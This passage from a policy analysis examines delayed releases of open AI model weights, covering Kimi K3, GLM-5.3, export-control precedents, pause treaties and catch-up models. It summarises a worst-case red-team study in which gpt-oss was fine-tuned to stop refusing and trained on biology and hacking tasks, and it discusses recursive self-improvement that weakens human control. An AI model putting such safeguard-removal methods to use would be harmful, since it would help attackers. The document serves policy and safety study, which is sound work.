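Moonshot and Z.ai kept promises to release weights after much shorter delays. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it announced the date it would release the weights, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported at the time. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirms that the 1.56-terabyte file appeared on 27 July, as promised. Seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter that day, most at Moonshot's own price.

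Moonshot tried to protect its revenue through K3's licence. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A similar clause might address resale in a sharing agreement, because companies that sell openly are easier to sue than spies.

Z.ai planned its two-week hold on GLM-5.3 to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, describes how vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access and opened the API, and it published the weights once the evaluations were complete, according to the framework.

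The weights came out three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The safety hold on a model with alarming hacking skills therefore lasted eleven days, the same as Moonshot's pause for Kimi K3. That is enough time to run tests and warn some partners, but rarely enough to put fixes in place.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but its concern about a short hold was reasonable. Z.ai had announced the length of the hold before the tests were finished, which left little room to extend it if the results were bad.

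### What did gpt-oss add?

The most detailed public attempt to measure the marginal risk of a release concerns gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The model was new, but a supplier would need the same kind of test before releasing an older one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could improve a finished model but could not build one as good from scratch.

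The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for obeying unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to work on expert material. Its weakest skill was spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles from security competitions.

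The retrained gpt-oss scored close to existing models. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss usually scored highest among open-weight models. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points more than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

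Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They hadn't given the rival models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. They had also cut several of its biology datasets by about half, with no clear effect on its biology scores.

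The abilities of existing models were already considerable. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models of the time scored within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how. Measuring only the risk added by a new release could not show whether the existing level of risk was tolerable.

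The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small additions can also accumulate. If each new open-weight model may score up to four points above the last on a test of dangerous skills, five releases could raise the best open-weight score by twenty points without any of them breaking the rule. OpenAI also used a recent release as its baseline when it compared the largest version of GPT-2 with the one it had published three months earlier.

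The framework by Tse and colleagues tries to deal with this by combining a moving test with a fixed one. How closely a developer must examine a model depends on its position relative to the closed frontier:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model level with the frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
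- A model well below the frontier needs only lighter checks.

A year-old model would usually fall into the last group. But the framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and other severe harms, and a developer is supposed to suspend the release of any model that crosses one, however old it is. Developers are also supposed to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed the total risk.

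The fixed test takes improved defences into account. Tse and colleagues weigh a model's abilities, likely users and conditions of use against how much harm a society can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to release in 2026 and acceptable in 2028, but only if hospitals had become harder to hack and DNA suppliers were checking their orders.

A supplier that expects to release a model later also needs to plan for this before training, because it can't filter the training data afterwards. Tse and colleagues think that removing hazardous material from the data is one of the most durable defences, because users can't easily restore what a model never learned. Wallace and colleagues' result suggests that just reducing the amount of biology in the data may not be enough. A supplier that promises to release every frontier model on a schedule has to treat each one as a future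 open-weight model from the start.

### Small models on a deadline

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a law that would let developers keep their frontier models but require them to publish a small companion to each. The companion would come out one to three months after the frontier model's deployment and have 0.5 to 5 per cent of its parameters, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3. The developer would train the companion on the same data and distil it from the larger model.

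The wait would give the developer time to look for dangerous abilities in the large model and test the small one. Regulators could fine a developer that missed the deadline or suspend its future releases, whereas no one could do either to xAI. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the frontier model's training budget.

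These models are for safety research, and are deliberately too small to replace the original commercially. But by Epoch AI's estimate, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card were about six to twelve months behind the frontier in 2025. An analog that was equally good for its size would perform roughly like the full model released after that delay, and the supplier could keep its large base model secret. The main danger is that a three-month wait is shorter than most estimates of the catch-up lag in hacking.

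The proposal cites generic medicines as a precedent. A drug company discloses its formula and trial results, and competitors can make the drug once the patent expires. The company knows in advance how long its advantage will last and can't extend the patent at will. A fixed release delay would offer recipients similar certainty. However, patents last for decades, and old model weights might help someone attack a power grid, a risk that old medicines don't carry.

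### An export rule that followed open models

The United States briefly had a rule that would have released closed weights from export control as they depreciated. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one.

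The exemption worked much like a matching rule for releases. When a developer published a stronger open-weight model, the closed models it overtook would no longer need a licence. The threshold would rise without a new US government decision, so how long the controls lasted would depend on how quickly open-weight models improved. Exporters could then send the old weights abroad but would not have to.

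NTIA, an agency in the same department, advises the president on telecommunications. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government track this lag, the time between when an ability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. NTIA found too little evidence at the time either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for good.

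The exemption was never tested in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials objected that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. These objections were mainly about chips and the ranking of countries, and they don't settle whether the best open-weight model is a sensible dividing line for closed weights. A regulator would also have had to decide what "less powerful" means for a model that is worse at mathematics but better at hacking.

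### From 7,000 to 190,000

The US government moved its export threshold for computers much more often. In the 1990s it controlled exports of fast computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

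| Decision announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in just over six years. The government left it unchanged for almost four years and then raised it five times in thirty months, so most of the increase came after July 1999. Ordinary computers had been getting closer to the threshold. In 1999 Apple's new desktop was fast enough to fall under some of the controls, and Apple advertised this.

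The president made these decisions with advice from several departments, and computer makers lobbied for higher limits. From late 1997, the law required the president to justify each increase to Congress and then wait before it took effect. The justification had to cover whether foreign buyers could already get such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how the sales would affect national security. In effect, Congress required the president to address both marginal risk (foreign availability) and absolute capability (military uses).

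In 1998, Congress's investigators, the General Accounting Office, criticized the study behind the 1995 decision. The study had concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. The investigators found that it lacked empirical evidence for this and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines. In 2002, they made a similar criticism of the president's report on the rise to 190,000 MTOPS, which relied on the growing availability of fast computers and did not properly assess the military uses of the machines that would be freed from control.

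The claim that computers were spreading was broadly right, and no government could have treated desktop computers as weapons for long. But officials treated availability as if it meant safety. A supplier that released old weights just because a free model had a similar overall score would make the same mistake.

The rules also depended on sellers knowing their customers. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American computer maker, sold four machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. A government that receives old weights could likewise pass them to an agency or company that the supplier did not mean to help.

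### Older chips for China

US policy on selling AI chips to China shows how quickly a supplier country can change its rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit within earlier export limits, and sales stopped. In July the administration agreed to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales.

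In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power on the measure used in export rules. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits. The government would take a 25 per cent cut.

The Commerce Department put the change into regulations in January 2026. It would consider licence applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips before shipment.

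This policy allows sales of the older generation of chips but not the newest, though nobody tied it to a fixed age or to what Chinese companies could already make. The H200 was well ahead of the chips that Huawei could produce in quantity. Supporters made a strategic argument about dependence, but the government's share of the revenue suggests that money mattered too. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips and distrusted the American ones. A state that is offered old model weights might refuse them for the same reasons.

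### Who moved the line, and why

The precedents differ in whether their limits moved with the frontier and in what drove the decision.

| Case | Did the limit move with technology? | Who decided | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partly, as others replicated it | OpenAI | Misuse research and a wish to set an example |
| Grok | No, promised dates only | Musk | The company's convenience, apparently |
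| GLM-5.3 | No, two weeks | Z.ai | Hacking tests, within a preset limit |
| gpt-oss | Yes, compared with current models | OpenAI | Measured risk, among other factors |
| AI Diffusion exemption | Yes, automatically | Commerce Department | Availability of open weights |
| 1990s computers | Yes, by repeated decisions | US president | Availability and industry pressure |
| H200 | Yes, by a single decision | US president | Revenue and industrial strategy |

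In every case the supplier alone decided on releases, and no recipient could force an overdue one. These cases therefore provide no evidence that a supplier would keep to a schedule during a dispute.

Measured risk clearly mattered only for gpt-oss and, to a lesser extent, GPT-2 and GLM-5.3. When governments decided, they mostly considered what others could already buy or what American companies stood to gain. That doesn't make their decisions wrong. Commercial pressure would probably affect decisions about weights differently, though. A chip maker earns money from every export, so it wants the export limit raised. A developer of closed models earns nothing from giving its weights away and risks competition from anyone who hosts them, so it would have reason to lobby for longer delays, unless the government paid it for each release or it used open weights to attract customers, as Moonshot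 and Z.ai do.

### Chips can be counted

Export officials can limit the damage from a bad decision about chips. If they regret licensing 10,000 H200s, the buyer has only those 10,000, and officials can refuse the next shipment, check where the first one went and wait for the chips to fail or become too expensive to run. A recipient of model weights can make as many copies as its disks will hold, even if the supplier regrets the release. Limiting exports to half of American sales therefore makes sense for chips but has no equivalent for weights.

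Trade in chips therefore preserves leverage. Lutnick's argument depended on Chinese companies needing more American chips later. A supplier of weights could tighten its policy, just as a president could lower the export threshold for computers again, but the tighter policy would apply only to later models.

Older weights are safer to release than older chips in one respect, because running many copies of an old model doesn't turn it into a frontier model. A thousand copies do more work of roughly the same quality, though the extra attempts help with some tasks, such as hacking. By contrast, a buyer can link many older chips to do the work of fewer new ones, and by 2002 linked computers had made a speed limit on each machine much less effective. Buyers of the H200, an older chip, can also use it to train or run the newest model they have.

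## What if AI development slows down or speeds up?

The faster developers produce better models and free substitutes, the sooner old weights lose value. Governments and companies can change that pace. In late 2026 some of them wanted to slow frontier development, while AI systems had begun to speed it up. A release delay that suits one pace may be much too short or too long at another.

### A paused frontier

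Some proposals would stop the frontier from advancing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to delay superintelligence (AI smarter than people at every cognitive task), potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the AI Diffusion rule, and restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing models.

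If a pause like this begins while a twelve-month release schedule is in force, the supplier still releases the locked models one after another, and within a year the recipient holds the most capable model in existence. The supplier then has no newer model to keep locked, so the recipient's copy doesn't fall behind while the pause lasts. A supplier negotiating a pause would have to suspend the releases or accept that recipients will catch up.

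During a pause, better free substitutes would also stop arriving. If the best open-weight model was four months behind when the pause began, it would stay that far behind, because its developer could not legally train a better one. The marginal risk of releasing the last models trained before the pause would therefore not shrink through rivals catching up. Defences could still improve, since software maintainers would have years to fix the flaws that those models can find. But this would do little to protect equipment that nobody updates or people under surveillance.

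The treaty's rules on chips would give the coalition some of the control that a supplier loses when it releases weights. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Moonshot recommends at least sixty-four accelerators for Kimi K3, so a recipient could lawfully run a model of that size only in a monitored facility. The coalition could shut that facility, though it couldn't take back the weights. A recipient could avoid this control by hiding its chips or using a much smaller model.

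If only the United States paused, developers elsewhere would overtake American models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It may take longer if that company had been relying on American progress to keep up.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If the leader is ahead by a capability gap *G*, the follower's speed is

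*a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research and δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. While the leader keeps moving, the follower always has something new to copy. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion slows with it, until the follower has little but its own research to rely on. If the gap was *G*₀ at the halt, the follower catches up after

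ln(1 + *u*) / δ months, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*.

The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace was *G*₀ / (*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind, which Gan calls the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

This equals 1 when the follower copies nothing, and it rises as copying becomes more important.

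Gan's main case has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, based on figures proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The ratio is then 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies 3.9 / 4.9, or 80 per cent, of the follower's progress before the halt. The formula also gives

δ = ln(4.9) / 12 ≈ 0.13,

so diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is 100 points, the follower starts at about 17 points a month and gains 69 points in the first six months. By then its speed has fallen to between 7 and 8 points a month, and the last 31 points take another six months.

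The published catch-up lags are raw leads, because the frontier kept moving while researchers measured them. With the same reliance on diffusion, Epoch AI's four-month lag would become eight months if the leaders stopped. But the 80 per cent follows from the assumed twelve months, and nobody has measured it. Z.ai's gains from its own post-training suggest that at least one follower does a good deal of research itself. Gan also tries lower shares in a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI models improve and chips accumulate. In that version, catching up takes 9.1 months if diffusion provides 61 per cent of the follower's initial progress, 7.6 months if it provides 41 per cent, and 6 months if there is no diffusion.

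### A visible lead that buys less time

Gan is mainly interested in a pause that both countries observe. The capability gap then stays fixed, but chips keep accumulating. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly resumes work catches up sooner the later it starts:

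| Start of the secret work | Time to reach the paused leader |
|---|---|
| Beginning of the pause | 12 months |
| After one year | 8.61 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months |

The other side has only that long to detect the cheating and respond. A shorter time requires more intensive monitoring, and there is a limit to what each country will pay for it. In Gan's example, the cost exceeds that limit when the time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unviable from the start.

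Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on it. If computing power doubled every three months, the 18.9 months would become 10.9. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because a follower with more chips can do research faster.

Weights can also gain value during a pause, because someone planning to break the agreement could run more copies of the same model on AI research each year. Defences might improve over the same period, but they would not remove that use.

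### How releases would change the race

Gan mentions that publishing capabilities affects diffusion between countries. Releasing weights would probably raise δ, because it reveals the architecture and makes distillation easier. If releases doubled δ in the simple formula, the follower would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve. A 10 per cent rise would save only about half a month. The true effect is unknown, but it should be small for models that followers have already matched.

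If the leader halts development, the release schedule limits how long the recipient takes to catch up. With a six-month delay, the recipient gets the leader's last model six months after the halt, instead of the twelve months it would have needed to match that model alone. An ally with that model is not necessarily a rival, but a leak would give a rival the same benefit.

A leak of this kind could undermine a pause, because an agreement between equals is harder to keep when whichever country cheats gets ahead immediately. How long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before the other side can no longer recover. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the two countries in Gan's analysis cannot sustain an agreement at all. If it takes twelve, they can sustain one until month 12.4. These figures assume that the countries have equal chips as well as equal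 models, so a country that received the weights but had few chips would be less of a threat.

### Slowing the leader

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes a speed limit, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

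The wait would slow development less than it might seem. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers lose little because they keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

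A rule that binds only the leader also helps its followers catch up. Gan simulates a similar rule, under which the leader's researchers must use a model that is some months old while a foreign follower keeps racing. The follower's catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months in an unrestricted race, but falls to 3.9 months under this rule. Old weights would then lose their positional value faster, and free substitutes would arrive sooner if the follower published its models. If every developer waited equally long, the lag in months might hardly change.

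A release schedule would need to account for the 90 days a developer must wait before using its own model for AI research. If the release delay were shorter than that, a recipient could use the model for AI research before the developer was allowed to. A three-month delay would avoid this only if both periods started on the same day.

### Slowing the followers

Governments can also try to hold followers back. Limits on the chips that foreign developers may buy, or use remotely, slow their own research. Action against distillation slows diffusion. Gan estimates the effect of rough equivalents on the time a follower needs to catch a halted leader:

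| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Follower's own research is 25 per cent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion helps most, but Gan does not model what any of these changes would cost or whether a government could achieve them. Preventing half of all diffusion might be much harder than slowing a follower's chip purchases.

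Chip limits could also lengthen the time between major open-weight releases. Suppose the leading open-weight developer, perhaps Moonshot, publishes a major model every six months, and each one is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. The lag grows to ten months by the time the next model is released. If chip limits stretch the interval to a year, the lag grows to sixteen months. A twelve-month-old vintage would then be better than any free model for part of the year, unless another open-weight developer released a competitive model in the meantime.

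Policies that hold followers back therefore make old weights more valuable to recipients and riskier to release. They are also hard to reconcile with a sharing agreement, because a government would be trying to limit how often rivals query its newest models while giving recipients slightly older ones that anyone with a copy could query without limit. Doing both makes sense only if rivals could learn little more from the older models.

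### Twelve months at a faster pace

When frontier development speeds up, a fixed delay covers more progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The table shows how many times longer the frontier model's tasks would be than those of a newly released vintage. It compares METR's rate with Mozilla's earlier estimate of 5.5 months and a hypothetical doubling of the pace.

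| Release delay | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 10 times | 102 times |

Even at a steady rate of progress, the gap in hours between the frontier and a year-old model grows. METR found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a year-old model would manage 2.7 hours. After another year on this trend, the frontier would reach about 270 hours and a newly released, year-old vintage would manage 27. The ratio would still be ten, but the gap would have grown from about 24 hours to more than 240.

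The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their estimated length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so time horizons would still grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 during a twelve-month delay. A plausible systematic error, however, could shift the estimates in hours by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time too.

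Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the irregularity was between 2 and 30 minutes, and the tasks that now separate old models from new ones are much longer than that.

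The larger problem is that a computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year-old model may therefore be far behind the newest one in programming but much less behind in policy analysis, which would suit a recipient that wants the old model for its civil service.

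Acceleration would also make defenders' work harder. A twelve-month delay would still give a hospital twelve months to prepare, but more new dangers would emerge in that time, and faster AI progress would not by itself make the hospital install updates any faster.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR assessed whether AI R&D was accelerating at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that the speed-up is clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models. The data for public models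 alone could instead be read as a single jump at Mythos with little other change in pace.

This is awkward for an agreement that relies on public data, because the frontier might be moving almost twice as fast inside a laboratory while outsiders see releases at the usual pace. Only the supplier would know how far behind each vintage really was.

The estimate is uncertain. METR had unusually broad access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

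### Old models that can do AI research

The strongest argument against relying on weights becoming outdated is that models might automate AI research. If a model can build its own successors, its owner could approach the frontier by starting with an old version and letting it improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could also make it harder for people to keep control. Amodei said in November that models could not yet do this without people but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times.

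Gould and Bostock's result gives the objection some support. If a company loses little by doing its research with a two-month-old model, someone else could probably do useful research with it too. But the result does not show that a twelve-month-old model would be nearly as good, especially if progress is fast.

Chips would limit how quickly a recipient could exploit such a model. Gan's equations allow a rough estimate. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and end with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from one to the other at full speed. Now give another country the same starting model but no later help, and let its computing power also double every six months:

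| Computing power relative to the leader | Time to reach the second level |
|---|---|
| Equal | 18 months |
| One quarter | 27 months |
| 1.7 per cent | 47 months |
| 0.1 per cent | 70 months |

The 1.7 per cent row matches the strength of the follower's own research in Gan's main case. These times assume that the country uses its chips as well as the leader does, though a state with no experience of frontier training probably would not. Even so, a country with a tiny fraction of the leader's computing power would reach that point in about six years, so the age of the weights would delay the danger but not remove it.

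The delay is enough only if the leader, once far ahead, can use its more advanced AI to protect everyone from a dangerous system built later. Otherwise the old weights would remain a threat however far behind they were. Gan runs the simulation under both assumptions. In an unrestricted race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and 99 per cent if both carry on to the end. These figures are not forecasts, because they follow from a deliberately pessimistic starting assumption, but the gap between them shows how much the risk depends on whether the leader can provide that protection.

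The objection may not yet apply to most old models, for two reasons. METR's results on open-ended tasks suggest that current models still need skilled researchers to choose what to work on, and many recipients have few such researchers. Free models may also gain the same research ability within months, so the objection is most serious for models that no free model has matched.

A supplier might have to decide soon. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in METR's investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. If a twelve-month delay counted internal use as deployment, the models in use at Anthropic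 in October 2026 would be due by October 2027.

### Dates, distances and ceilings

An agreement could adapt to changes in pace by not basing release on age alone. It could set a vintage's release for when the frontier is a fixed distance ahead, such as two doublings of task length. Or it could keep an age limit but bar the release of any model that can complete tasks longer than, say, 100 hours. The table compares these rules, starting from a frontier task length of 27 hours.

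| Rule | Frontier paused | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after twelve months | Recipient gets the frontier model within a year | Vintage is 10 times behind when released | 102 times behind |
| Release when two doublings behind | The newest vintages never come out | Release after 7 months | Release after less than 4 months |
| Never release above 100 hours | No vintage reaches the ceiling | Models from about 7 months onwards stay locked | Models from about 3½ months onwards stay locked |

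A fixed release date is the easiest rule to check. But it gives away the supplier's whole lead if development pauses, and it leaves the recipient with a poor substitute for access if progress is rapid. A rule based on how far a model is behind the frontier corrects both problems from the supplier's point of view. The recipient would dislike that rule in a pause, because the supplier could keep its best models locked forever by not developing new ones.

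Of the three rules, only a ceiling directly limits absolute capability. But a rapidly advancing frontier soon passes the ceiling, and the recipient then gets no new vintages. The parties could raise a ceiling on hacking ability as defences improved. It is harder to say what would justify raising a ceiling on the ability to automate AI research, other than much better methods for controlling the resulting systems.

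Measurement is also difficult. If a systematic error shifted METR's task lengths by a factor of 2.3, the date on which the frontier reached the 100-hour ceiling would move by more than four months in either direction. Anthropic's threshold would be a poor substitute because it measures a company's rate of progress, which depends on its chips and staff as well as its models. A release decision needs a test of the weights themselves, such as how much they speed up a research team with the recipient's resources. A neutral laboratory would have to run the test and publish enough detail for the recipient to check the result. Anthropic's redactions suggest that a supplier might resist this disclosure.

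The most practical combination is probably a fixed date for most vintages and a ceiling only for the ability to automate AI research. Temporary halts could deal with unexpected dangers in hacking or biology. For any model above the ceiling, the recipient would again depend on hosted access that the supplier could end, with the last vintage below the ceiling as its fallback.
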